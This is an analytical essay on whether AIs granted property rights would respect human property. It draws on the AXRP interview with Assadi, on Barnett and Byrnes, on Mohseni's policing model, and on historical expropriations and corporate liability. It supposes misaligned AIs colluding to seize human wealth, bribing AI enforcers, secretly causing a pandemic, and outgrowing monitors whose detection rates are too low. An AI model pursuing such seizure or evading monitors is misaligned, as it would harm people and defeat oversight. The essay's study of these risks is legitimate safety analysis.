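In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Filan, Assadi says that secure property settles who may use what, so nobody has to go door to door each night looking for an empty house. It also gives owners a reason to work and invest, since someone who expects to lose a restaurant tomorrow may not bother to clean the floors today. Like other focal points, the arrangement lasts because everyone expects everyone else to keep to it.

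Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Everyone else would get about $3,000. Assadi thinks Americans don't do this partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because it would make all other owners fear for their own property.

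The fear wouldn't have to be great. If all the property in the country is worth $150 trillion, Alaska's share is about 0.7%, so the other states would lose overall if the seizure lowered the value of everything by more than 0.7%. If people owned half of the world's property, AIs could gain from taking it even if that caused a severe economic crisis, but if people owned 1%, a mild recession would cancel the gain. People might therefore become safer as their share shrinks, which is the opposite of what happens when their safety depends on being able to work or fight. But robbing a small minority would probably cause less alarm.

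Assadi doesn't think respect for property is a human instinct. Hunter-gatherers typically require good hunters to share what they kill, and punish those who refuse with ridicule, exile and sometimes murder. If property rights spread because large economies need them, AIs could need them too, even without human values.

AIs would keep the convention only if they would lose more than they gained by switching to another. Assadi considers three alternatives, in which property belongs to one dominant AI, to the AIs that are best at coordinating, or to AIs in general.

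He accepts that an AI able to run the whole economy alone would have no reason to respect anyone's property, since it would have nobody to coordinate with. He thinks this is unlikely because he expects AI to improve gradually. Still, this scenario makes up a large part of the 5 to 10% risk of extinction or enslavement that he told Filan would remain even if AIs had property rights. He guesses that the risk is about twice as high without them.

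AIs with superhuman skill at coordinating might band together against everyone else, but Assadi argues that even perfectly rational agents can fail to agree, because they can't always prove what they know or guarantee what they will do later. Showing each other their code wouldn't solve this, since nobody can read a neural network's intentions from it. He also doubts that differences in skill usually lead to robbery. Amazon uses legal and software systems that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, but it doesn't take his ice cream. The example is only partly reassuring, because the seller can call on police who are independent of Amazon.

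Assadi sees no reason why AIs would adopt a rule that only AIs may own property when they could form alliances that include people. He thinks they would be more tempted to adopt it if people denied them all rights, which would give them a common grievance. He would let AIs earn wages, own property and make contracts once their goals are fairly consistent across situations.

These rights would also affect what companies build, because if AIs could keep their wages, a company could recover its training costs only by making an AI that chose to give it some of those wages. Filan pointed out that a company able to do this could presumably align the AI in other ways too, which would leave little for property rights to add. Assadi replied that he expects early AIs to be easy to align, but that values will drift as later generations replace them. His plan therefore relies on alignment to protect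 people at first and gradually shifts to relying on property rights.

### Getting rich within the law

Matthew Barnett argues that AIs would have little reason to overturn a legal system that was making them rich. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it steals, it risks prison or deactivation, either of which would stop it from making paperclips. If it can own property, it can get a job and buy them.

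AIs could end up with nearly everything this way. Suppose people and AIs each own half of all property, and human property grows by 5% a year while AI property grows by 20%. After 20 years, people own about 6% of the total, although their property is worth more than two and a half times what it was. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett calls it "peaceful human disempowerment" when people lose much of their relative wealth and power without violence. The term wouldn't cover a future in which AIs made the atmosphere too hot for people to survive.

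Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who debated Barnett in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, replied that an AI can be rich and still want more. The paperclip AI can make more paperclips with property than without it, but it might make even more if it also secretly started a pandemic and took what the victims left behind.

Wealth makes an AI more cautious. AIs that owned 94% of everything and risked it all to take the other 6% would gain on average only if their chance of failure was below 6%. This is a strong deterrent as long as they have a real chance of failing. But people with 6% of the world's resources might not be able to maintain that chance, and an AI might find ways to steal while risking only a little of its own wealth.

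### Could AIs draw the line at usefulness?

Filan's main objection on AXRP was that property rights are valuable because they encourage useful work, so AIs would lose little by taking them away from people who did none. Alaskans work and invest, and other Americans can easily imagine themselves in their position. AIs could adopt the rule that only useful agents keep their property. An AI with a job would then have no reason to worry when other AIs robbed humans.

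Assadi replied that a job doesn't protect an AI from becoming obsolete. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, and the weakest still has work. Newer models will eventually do that work better, and the weakest AIs will then be in the same position as people, with savings but no work that anyone would pay them for. Expecting this, they would oppose a rule that lets others seize the savings of those who can no longer earn. Barnett argues similarly, comparing this to the way people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old themselves.

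The strength of this motive depends on how much robbing people would raise an AI's own risk of being robbed later. Suppose a generation of AIs could take 5 units from people and expects to retire with 100 units of its own. If the robbery made later AIs 20 percentage points more likely to take those savings, it would lose 20 units on average, so it would leave people alone. If the robbery made them only 2 points more likely to do so, it would lose 2 units on average and still gain 3 overall. An AI has no such motive if it is certain that its successors will rob it, or certain that they won't, whatever it does.

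We have some evidence about how people respond to this kind of reasoning. If AIs may one day treat us as we treat weaker species, we have a reason to stop killing pigs. But Filan has the impression that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians. Assadi answered that pigs can't take part in a system of mutual restraint, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat humans, whereas AIs will know from the start that newer AIs are coming. The second point doesn't apply to people who work on AI risk, because they think about powerful AIs for a living.

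### What Assadi's reply requires

AIs have reason to fear becoming obsolete only if AI progress continues. If AIs eventually reached a design that nobody could improve, the final generation could rob all the earlier ones without fearing a successor. The generation before it would expect to be robbed anyway, so it would gain nothing by behaving well, and the same would then be true of each earlier generation, as with a war whose date everyone knows. Deterrence therefore requires that no generation be sure it is the last. Assadi suggests that fashions and ways of running companies might keep changing after physical technology stopped improving, which would still make some AIs obsolete, but he calls this idea very speculative.

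He also argues that AIs that never become obsolete may still depend on others that do. In an example he discussed with Filan, the strongest AIs do 60% of the work and weaker AIs do 40%. If the strongest AIs robbed people, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher pay. Suppose people receive 3% of all income as owners, and the weaker AIs receive 40% as wages. A 10% raise for the weaker AIs would cost the strongest 4% of all income, more than the 3% they would gain from the robbery. A 5% raise would cost them only 2%, so the robbery would be worthwhile.

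Filan suggested that the strongest AIs could avoid a strike by seizing the weaker AIs' computers and running copies of themselves on them. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first. He added that a small, cheap model may always be best for some simple, repetitive jobs, so the strongest AIs would have to build new ones. That is plausible, but a model that does only such jobs may not be able to organise a strike.

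The argument also assumes that AIs care whether their successors take their property. People usually want to spend their savings themselves or leave them to someone they choose. An AI that wants paperclips wouldn't mind if its successor took everything it owned, as long as the successor wanted paperclips too. So if AIs solved their own alignment problem and could build successors that shared their goals, they wouldn't need a rule that protects the retired, and they would have less reason to respect human property.

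AIs might also avoid retirement by upgrading themselves. Assadi asked why people couldn't do the same and stay useful. Filan thought upgrading people would be harder, because engineers can design AIs to be upgraded, whereas human brains didn't evolve to be.

Finally, AIs have to see robbing people as a threat to their own property. Under Filan's rule that only useful agents may own property, every AI has to worry that it might stop being useful. A rule that only AIs may own property gives them no such worry, because an AI never turns into a human. That makes it harder for Assadi to answer than Filan's rule.

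Assadi's best answer is that people and AIs will have done business together for a long time before AIs could do without people. If AIs work for companies that people partly own, and lend people money against their houses, then confiscating human property would hurt many AIs directly. Assadi also points to conquerors who left local owners much of their land, as the British did with some Indian royal families. But AIs that expected to gain from excluding people could first remove this protection by selling their shares in human companies and calling in their loans.

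### Copies of one model

So far we have assumed that there are many AIs with different interests, but a developer can run a million copies of one model. If two copies both want paperclips, they don't mind which of them owns the factory, so neither has to fear that the other will rob it. Copies that each wanted wealth for themselves could still come into conflict, so identical training makes cooperation much easier but doesn't guarantee it. Filan noted that AIs could also examine each other's training records to check how similar they were.

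Byrnes expects large numbers of AIs to have identical goals and communicate very fast, which could leave a few of them, or even one, in control of massive resources. He also argues that if AIs don't care about people, they could all gain by agreeing to take what people own, and that very competent AIs would reach such an agreement.

Assadi has good reasons to doubt this when the AIs are rivals, since rivals hide things from each other and break their promises. Those reasons are much weaker for copies of one model. If such copies owned 90% of all AI property, a robbery would frighten only the owners of the other 10%. People's safety would depend on the number of independent owners, which could be far smaller than the number of AIs.

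Having many independent owners creates a different problem, because each may be tempted to steal. Suppose that stealing $1 million from people causes enough alarm to lower the value of all AI property by $10 million. An AI that owns 1% of that property loses $100,000 and comes out $900,000 ahead. Only an AI that owns more than 10% would lose by stealing. Small owners may want the law to protect property in general and still break it themselves. Large owners have less reason to steal, but there are fewer of them, so they could collude more easily.

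Filan also worried about chain reactions, since each AI has less reason to respect property once others have stopped. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of taking human property. With 100 AIs, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought that AIs might police each other to protect the system.

### How much policing is enough?

Mohseni's model of cheating among AIs, which spread faster the more they keep, shows how strict the policing would have to be. Write x_a for the share of resources that aligned AIs leave people, q for the chance that monitors detect a misaligned AI, and σ for the fraction of its resources they then seize. Misaligned AIs spread if

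σq < x_a

or in words, if the average penalty is smaller than the share that aligned AIs give up. If, as before, aligned AIs leave people 5% and monitors seize half of what an offender has, the result depends on detection:

| Detection (q) | Average penalty | Misaligned AI keeps | Aligned AI keeps | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 10% | 90% | 95% | Misaligned AIs die out |
| 0.1 | 5% | 95% | 95% | Neither kind gains |
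| 0.08 | 4% | 96% | 95% | Misaligned AIs take over |

With detection at 0.08, misaligned AIs gain only about 1% per round on aligned AIs, if each AI's size in a round is proportional to what it kept in the round before. Starting with 1% of all AI resources, they would need about 440 rounds to reach half, compared with about 90 if there were no policing. Such a slow change could be hard to notice, because most AIs would still be treating people well for most of that time.

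The more aligned AIs leave to people, the stricter policing has to be. If they left people 20% of their resources and monitors still seized half, the detection rate would have to be above 40%. Monitors could make up for poor detection by seizing more, but even if they seized everything, the detection rate would have to exceed the share that aligned AIs give up.

If the monitors come from the population they watch, the outcome also depends on what share of that population is misaligned at the start. Suppose the monitors would catch 12% of offenders if every monitor were honest. Misaligned AIs would then die out if they began as less than a sixth of the population and take over if they began as more.

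A few very generous AIs can't solve the problem either. When one AI gives people something, every AI that cares about people is pleased, so each would rather another AI did the giving. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. The generous AIs therefore grow more slowly than the rest. If even one AI with some resources isn't aligned enough, people's share eventually falls to or below what they need to be as well off as they were before AI.

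Mohseni also simulates a transition in which AIs become more capable and independent while monitors get worse at detecting misalignment. At the start, 80% of the AIs have an alignment of at least 0.99. If the mix of AIs never changes, people fall below their old standard of living three-quarters of the way through the transition. This happens 68% of the way through with slow selection among AIs, and 29% of the way through with fast selection.

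All of these results assume that AIs spread faster when they keep more resources. For now, developers decide which models to copy, and they can choose the ones that treat people well. Mohseni counts this as a form of policing, since his penalties include an AI's losses when a developer retires it or its customers leave. This policing works as long as developers can tell which models are aligned and can still retire the others.

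### Who would enforce the law?

Once people can't punish AIs, other AIs would have to. Byrnes thinks Barnett underestimates how much law today depends on people's motives. According to Byrnes, almost everyone wants to behave in ways the people they respect would approve of, and perhaps 1% are sociopaths who don't care. This makes it fairly easy to find honest police officers, judges and tax officials. If every AI were like the 1%, any AI with access to weapons or money would be a potential thief, including those responsible for preventing theft.

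Barnett answered that respect for property and contracts comes from culture, not biology. People adopted these rules because they worked, so he expects rational AIs facing similar problems to adopt similar ones. He may well be right about where the rules came from, but people who grow up with a rule often follow it even when nobody is watching, which is why they can enforce it on others. An AI that had adopted the rule only as a strategy would follow it only as long as that served its goals.

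Suppose a group of AIs could take 5 units of property from people. They could offer an AI police force 2 units to ignore the theft and still keep 3. If the police don't care about the law, they will refuse only if they expect to lose more than 2 units by accepting, so somebody has to watch the police. Several police forces could watch each other, each punishing any that took bribes or failed to punish those that did. This could work even if none of them cared about people. But the same police forces could just as easily enforce a rule that people own nothing, and they would all gain by switching to it together.

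Mohseni concludes that binding institutions only move the alignment question to the enforcer. Assadi's argument suggests an exception, because an AI might protect human property out of self-interest if failing to do so would endanger its own. So Mohseni's conclusion seems right if AIs can easily separate their property from human property, but it is too strong otherwise.

AIs may be able to stop protecting human property without confiscating any of it. AI police could stop answering calls from people while protecting AIs as before. This would save them money and give other AIs little reason for alarm. An enforcer committed to applying the law equally would keep answering the calls, even if it didn't like people. But, as with a treaty agent, people would be relying on its motives, because nobody would punish it for ignoring them.

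While people still have influence over the rules, they could make this kind of neglect harder by keeping their wealth in the same investment funds as AIs. A court couldn't then ignore thefts from human investors without harming AI investors too. People would still need their own homes and farmland, though, and AIs could easily tell that humans lived there.

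## What has happened to owners who could not defend themselves?

If AIs hold most of the power, people will own things they can't defend. Many human groups have been in that position, and Guive Assadi cites several of them to argue that the strong rarely take everything. Economists have offered three main explanations for why a stronger party holds back. These explanations differ most over owners who neither produce anything nor threaten anyone, as people would be if AIs did all the work.

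### Why would the strong hold back?

Olson (1993) argues in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that villagers have little reason to produce anything when passing gangs of bandits take whatever they can carry. A bandit who settles in the village and keeps other thieves out can collect more by taking a regular share, because villagers who keep the rest will plant and save. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, whose subjects apparently preferred his heavy taxes to raids by roving bandits.

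This restraint depends on how long the ruler expects to stay. Suppose a group of lenders owns £20,000 and pays him £3,000 a year in tax. If he expects to rule for ten more years, he can collect £30,000 from them, so he protects them. If he expects to rule for only five, he can collect £15,000, so he does better by taking their capital.

Olson's ruler cares about income he can tax, whoever receives it. If he gives a landlord's farm to one of his generals, the farm will yield as much tax as before, as long as the tenants keep working. An idle owner is therefore safe only if robbing him would frighten people who work. Rulers may also want things other than revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) expresses doubt that Stalin and Mao behaved like profit-maximisers.

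North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that lenders need firmer protection than a ruler's self-interest. A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay his debts, but that reason weakens during a war he may not survive. In 1604–5, the English Crown borrowed £111,891 for a year, and in December 1609 it still owed £20,363. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown couldn't change such agreements without the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth. Government borrowing then grew more than tenfold in nine years. Critics dispute this account, including Hodgson (2016) in *1688 and all that*. If it is right, owners can be safe without working, as many of the landlords and lenders whom Parliament protected were. They were safe because they had a say in the rules, so Parliament offered much less protection to people who had none.

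Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, distinguish the formal power a constitution gives some people from the power others have in practice because they have money or weapons, or can organise a revolt. They argue that whoever has more of both kinds chooses the economic rules and can't credibly promise not to change them later. In explaining the economics prize it gave the three men, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) describes this commitment problem as the reason bad institutions often persist.

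On this account, an idle owner could stay safe for a long time, because constitutions change slowly and wealth buys influence. But an owner who had lost both kinds of power could not stop the rules from changing.

### Owners who kept what they had

Retirees in rich democracies are the most encouraging case. Few of them work or could fight, yet most receive their pensions and keep their savings. Olson points out that people in secure democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected a later generation to seize the money.

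But retirees also vote. In the 2024 American election, about three-quarters of citizens over 65 voted, compared with about half of those under 25. The law protects retirees' pensions less firmly than many of them probably assume. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, had paid into Social Security for years when the US government deported him for having once belonged to the Communist Party and stopped his pension. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court allowed this, ruling that workers have no property right in future benefits. So American retirees rely on Congress not to cut their pensions, and Nestor, who wasn't a citizen, couldn't vote in congressional elections.

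Even votes don't always protect people who live on savings. German bondholders could vote in 1923, when hyperinflation made their bonds worthless. A 1925 law restored a quarter of the value of many mortgages but much less for government bonds, which the state itself owed.

Small states also own a great deal that they couldn't defend. Norway's oil fund holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, mostly in countries that Norway could never threaten. Those countries benefit from being places where foreigners can safely invest, and many are Norway's allies. (Governments do sometimes freeze the reserves of states they are in conflict with.)

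A state that loses its independence can also lose its property abroad, even if its claim to that property has not changed. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had gold at the Bank of England when the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940. For the next half century, they had no government at home to press their claim. Britain refused to hand the gold over to the Soviets, but in the late 1960s it sold the gold and used the proceeds to settle British claims against Moscow. After the three countries regained their independence, Britain gave them an equal amount of gold.

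Assadi's main example of protection is British India, where some royal families kept their lands until after the British left. The British left hundreds of princes in place, but only after trying to take more. Between 1848 and 1856, the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several princely states, in some cases by refusing to recognise a ruler's adopted heir. Anger at this helped cause the rebellion of 1857. Many of the remaining princes sided with the British in the rebellion, and in 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights. The princes kept their lands because they were useful allies and because annexing more states looked dangerous.

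Independent India needed the princes much less than the British had. Its constitution guaranteed them annual payments in return for giving up their states. In 1970, the government tried to end the payments by withdrawing its recognition of the princes, but the Supreme Court stopped it. In 1971, Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments. Assadi describes a similar but hypothetical case, in which 49 US states amend the constitution to rob Alaska.

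### The king's moneylenders

The Crown in medieval England protected the country's Jewish minority while doing so was profitable, and then ruined it. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama, 2010) describes a community of 3,000 to 5,000 people in a country of about four million. The Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, so Jewish lenders had little competition and made large profits, which the king taxed. From the 1190s, royal officials helped the lenders collect their debts and guarded them from attack. The officials also registered the loans, which let the king see exactly how much he could take.

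In the 1230s Henry III usually demanded about £3,000 at a time from England's Jewish moneylenders and allowed them several years to pay. Then he needed money for foreign wars, so he demanded £13,333 in 1241 and another £40,000 in 1244, before they had finished paying the first sum. He also forbade them to leave the country. By the 1250s they had little left to tax.

In 1290, Edward I expelled England's Jews and seized their houses and unpaid loans. Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, argues, much as Olson would, that taxing the lenders was worth more than robbing them until the king needed more money and rival lenders appeared. Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, cites a rough estimate by the historian E. A. Bond that Jewish wealth was at most about £6,000 in 1274. By comparison, Italian merchants bought over £23,000 of English wool in a typical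 year.

Koyama doubts that the Italians were the reason, since they lent to a tiny elite and didn't replace the Jewish lenders. Edward also gained little directly. He gave many of the houses to his supporters and never collected most of the £20,000 in loans. His main gain was a tax worth £116,346, the largest that Parliament granted to any medieval English king. Parliament wanted Jewish moneylending to end, partly because the king could use it to raise money without Parliament's consent. Edward had a reputation for breaking promises, so expelling the lenders was the only way to show he wouldn't bring the system back.

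This account makes North and Weingast's theory less reassuring for people without seats in Parliament. In 1290 the Crown made a promise to Parliament believable by expelling England's Jews, who had no seats there, and Parliament was the body that later held the Crown to its promises.

Other people's finances depended on the lenders', but this did not protect the lenders either. Henry taxed them so heavily that they had to call in loans early or sell them cheaply to courtiers, who then seized the borrowers' land. Many landowners therefore suffered from the king's demands, but they responded by attacking Jewish lending. During the civil war of the 1260s, rebels destroyed loan records and massacred Jews in several towns. Assadi hopes that close business ties would give AIs a reason to defend human property, but here the people with such ties found it easier to attack the lenders than to defend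 them.

### The Cherokee win in court

The Cherokee did much of what Assadi recommends for a weaker group living beside a stronger one. By the late 1820s they had modern farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and they took their disputes with the state of Georgia to American courts. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson didn't make it comply. In 1835, a small group of Cherokee without authority from their government signed a treaty giving up the land for $5 million. The army forced most of the nation west in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 people died.

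They were among roughly 80,000 Native Americans whom the United States moved across the Mississippi. An Atlantic review of the historian Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* puts the deaths at more than 25,000. Cherokee and Choctaw warriors had fought alongside Jackson in the 1810s, but that service didn't protect their nations from removal.

Assadi argues that Indian removal was a mistake even on selfish grounds. He says Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, which pressed tribes to take up modern farming and give up most of their land, was succeeding with the Cherokee. In his view, when Jackson broke the treaties, other tribes had less reason to trust American offers, and the wars in the West became more expensive. Government spending partly supports his argument. Congress budgeted $500,000 for removal, but it cost about $75 million, according to Saunt's figures in *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes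 an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*.

However, taxpayers across the country bore most of the cost, while planters and speculators in the South got the land. Olson points out that a group earning 1% of the national income bears only 1% of any damage to the economy, so it gains from taking $1 for itself as long as this costs the country less than $100. Removal could therefore be foolish for the United States and still profitable for those who pushed for it.

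The government took better care of some Native money than of Native land. It kept much of the payment for ceded land in trust funds, which it invested in state bonds for roads, canals and railways (Connolly, 2018). *The Case of the Abstracted Indian Bonds* (The Journal of the Civil War Era, 2022) recounts that when bonds went missing from a government safe, the commissioner of Indian affairs concluded that the United States had to bear the loss. One of the funds belonged to the Delawares and held nearly $1 million from land they had been forced to abandon. Replacing the bonds would cost the government little compared with giving back the land.

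### Could anyone negotiate with the Tasmanians?

Assadi accepts that total expropriation may have been profitable in the British colonisation of Tasmania. He considers it a special case because the technological gap was enormous and the Aboriginal Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the colonists could negotiate.

Settlers in Tasmania wanted the island's grassland for sheep, and from the mid-1820s they fought the Aboriginal Tasmanians in what historians call the Black War. In 1830, the colony sent more than 2,000 men across the island in a line to drive the Aboriginal Tasmanians out, but they captured only two people. The government had more success with George Augustus Robinson, who travelled among the remaining groups, learned some of their languages and persuaded them to stop fighting. The colony then exiled about 200 of them to Flinders Island, where most soon died. In 1846, some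 of the survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had made an agreement with the colony's governor and had kept their side of it.

The Tasmanians could make a deal and remember its terms, but they had no way to hurt the colony once they had stopped fighting. This weakens a point Assadi makes in people's favour, that AIs could talk to us and make agreements, because the British could do both with the Tasmanians. The Tasmanians did not die out entirely, and their descendants live in Tasmania today.

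### Citizens of the same country

Owners can be dispossessed without a large technological gap or a separate legal system. Most of the roughly 500,000 Jews in Germany in 1933 were citizens, and many had fought for the country in the First World War. The Nazi government pressed them to sell their businesses cheaply, fined them a billion marks after the pogrom of November 1938, and took a quarter of the wealth of many who emigrated. From November 1941, a decree gave the state the property of the Jews it deported. Business rivals and neighbours also gained by buying shops and furniture at low prices. The harm to Germany is hard to separate from that of the war it started, but it included the loss of many of its best scientists.

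An essay on the history website Bunk warns against equating these deportations with the American ones of the 1830s, because their scale and intent were so different. But in both cases, officials took much of the property through laws and paperwork.

In 1942, the US government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. Families had days or weeks to sell farms, shops and cars to buyers who knew about the deadline. Some white farmers had openly lobbied to have their competitors removed. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Congress later paid about $37 million for lost property, a quarter of what the owners had claimed, and in 1988 it granted each survivor $20,000.

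Hawaii was much closer to the fighting than the West Coast was, but its authorities detained only a small fraction of its Japanese residents, who were more than a third of the population. The islands' economy couldn't have run without them. On the West Coast, where Japanese residents were a small minority, other farmers could take over their land.

### What made the difference?

| Owners | Could they vote? | Did the takers need them? | What happened |
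| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retirees in rich democracies | Yes, in large numbers | Little | Mostly kept their property |
| Indian princes, 1858–1947 | No | Yes, as allies | Kept their estates |
| Indian princes, 1971 | Yes, but they were few | No | Lost their guaranteed payments |
| Jews in England, 1290 | No | Less than before | Lost homes and loans |
| Cherokee, 1838 | No | No | Lost their land |
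| Aboriginal Tasmanians, by the 1830s | No | No | Lost their land |
| Jews in Germany, 1933–45 | Not after 1935 | Not in the government's view | Lost almost everything |
| Japanese Americans on the West Coast, 1942 | Citizens could, but they were few | Somewhat | Lost much, partly repaid |

The owners who did well had either many votes or something the stronger side needed. Sharing a legal system with the stronger side helped less than Assadi's argument requires. The Cherokee and the Indian princes each won in their country's highest court but still lost their property. A shared legal system did make later compensation more likely, as it did for Japanese Americans, but only because voters and politicians eventually wanted to pay.

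Family ties sometimes protected people when the law didn't. Most of the German Jews who lived openly through the war had non-Jewish spouses, whose relatives the government was reluctant to provoke. But John Ross, the principal chief of the Cherokee, lost his home even though most of his ancestors were Scottish.

Eight cases can't show how often the strong rob the weak. Groups that kept their property, or survived to reclaim it, left more records than groups that disappeared. But historians write more about robberies than about the many years without one.

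The takers in all these cases were also human, and it isn't clear whether an AI would be more or less likely to take property than they were. Racial and religious hatred drove several of the takings, and an AI might feel none. But conscience limited some of them, and an AI might lack that too. Missionaries went to prison for the Cherokee, and later generations of Americans felt ashamed of the camps.

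### Did the others fear being next?

Assadi's argument works only if robbing one group alarms other owners enough to make them resist.

This did happen in India, where Dalhousie's annexations alarmed other rulers and the British changed course, but they did so after a large armed rebellion. In England, the Riccardi, an Italian banking family, were Edward I's main lenders when he expelled the Jews, and four years later he seized the Riccardi's assets too. In France, Philip IV expelled the Jews in 1306 and arrested the Templars, a rich religious order, in 1307. Both kings robbed one group of lenders and then another. Fear of being next didn't protect the first victims, because the later victims were making money from the king and couldn't have stopped him.

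In the United States, the taking of Native land doesn't seem to have frightened investors. *Financing Dispossession* (Saunt, 2019) describes cotton growing in soil that had belonged to Native Americans only months or years before. Bankers in the northeastern states and abroad were essential to the removals, according to a summary in *Process*. They had no reason to think the government would take their property next, since it had made plain whose land it was taking. German industrialists could reason similarly in the 1930s. The Nazi government told them what to produce but let most of them keep their factories.

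Assadi's strongest evidence that expropriation is ruinous comes from Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy called War Communism, the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, seized grain from peasants and banned private trade. Assadi said on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The policy did great damage, but the civil war Russia was fighting at the time also contributed to the collapse.

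But the Bolsheviks were taking from nearly everyone, including the peasants who grew the food. A peasant who expected to lose his grain had no reason to plant more than his family could eat. This is good evidence that robbing people who work does serious economic damage, but it tells us little about the damage from robbing those who don't.

Later events suggest that the second cost may be low. In 1921, Lenin let peasants sell their surplus again and allowed small private businesses to reopen. By the late 1920s, output had returned to roughly its prewar level. The Soviet government didn't return the landlords' estates or repay the foreigners who had lent money to the tsar. The economy recovered once people who worked could keep more of what they produced, which is close to the rule Filan thought AIs might adopt.

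## Do fines and liability deter large companies?

Governments also penalise large companies, which are far richer and better organised than most of the people they could harm. These companies are the closest existing parallel to a powerful AI subject to human law. They can own property, make contracts and sue, which are the rights Salib and Goldstein would give AIs, and their main goal, profit, often conflicts with what other people want.

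### When the harm is bigger than the company

A court can't collect more than a company has. Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that this limit can lead companies to take too little care. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a plant that could cause $10 billion of damage. The most it can lose is $1 billion, so it takes only as much care as it would if the damage were $1 billion.

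Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of harm but the company responsible would lose only $1 billion. If the chance of an accident is 1% a year, the average harm is $100 million a year, but the company's average loss is only $10 million. It will therefore refuse to spend $30 million a year on equipment that would prevent the accident. It may also build a plant that does more harm than good on average.

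A negligence rule, under which the company pays only if it was careless, can help. Suppose proper care costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.6%, and the company must pay $1 billion if it is held liable. If it is liable for every accident, care lowers its expected payments by $4 million, which is less than the care costs. If it is liable only when it was careless, care lowers them by the full $10 million. But the court has to know what proper care is, and for a new kind of AI there may be no agreed answer.

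Insurance is another remedy, but the company won't want to buy $10 billion of cover, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover damage it would never have had to pay for. A government can make insurance compulsory, and Shavell finds that this improves safety if the insurer can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. Otherwise, a fully insured company has no financial reason to be careful.

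In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019) finds in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that small drillers then did much less environmental damage and produced less. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers' violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' violations hardly changed. The small drillers with the worst records left the business.

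The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that nearly 8,900 inactive wells in Texas belong to companies that are bankrupt or no longer exist. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen on large oil and gas bankruptcies between 2018 and 2020, found that the companies held $281 million in environmental bonds but estimated that they owed $1.6 billion for environmental damage.

Companies also respond when the law reduces their liability. In 1998, the US Supreme Court made it harder in some parts of the country to make parent companies pay for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that this raised the subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5 to 9%. Akey and Appel note in their slides that the increase came mainly from subsidiaries with weak finances. The likely cause was lower spending on pollution control.

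The Texas and Supreme Court studies both use a change in the law that affected some companies more than others, so they are good evidence that companies care how much they could lose. Large drillers could already afford to pay for the damage they might do, which is probably why they didn't change their behavior. If an AI system could do trillions of dollars of damage, its developer could be as rich as the largest oil company and still, like a small driller, be unable to pay for it.

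### Do inspections work better than fines?

Most research on corporate crime can't isolate the effect of a penalty so clearly. For *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Simpson, Rorie and colleagues searched 41 databases and other sources for studies of how laws and enforcement affect corporate crime, and averaged the results. The table gives their averages for studies that compared companies at one point in time and reported correlations. A positive number means that more enforcement went with less crime.

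| What the authorities did | Number of estimates | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punished offenders | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Inspected and regulated | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Combined several measures | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Only the combined measures had a clear effect, and it was small, since a correlation of 0.11 explains about 1% of the differences in offending between companies. Eight other estimates, which compared groups of companies, showed a large deterrent effect, so the evidence on regulation conflicts. Of the 25 averages that Simpson and colleagues calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Studies with weaker designs were more likely to find a deterrent effect.

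Penalties may still be useful. Officials tend to inspect and punish the companies they suspect most, which can make it look as if enforcement causes crime. Comparing strict and lax enforcement also doesn't show what companies would do with no enforcement at all.

In *What Works*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) repeated the exercise with 80 estimates from 58 studies. Again, only combinations of measures had a consistent effect. Regulation was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, though not in every type of study. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a commentary on the review, attributes much of this effect to inspections, because they make detection more likely. In the terms used earlier, inspections raise q, while larger fines raise L.

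The best evidence on close supervision comes from monitors whom the US government places inside companies that have broken the law. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) studied 193 settlements between 2001 and 2019 in which prosecutors agreed to postpone or drop charges in return for reforms. About a third of the settlements required a monitor. While the monitor was on site, these companies committed 18 to 25% fewer violations than similar companies without one. After the monitor left, violations returned to their old level.

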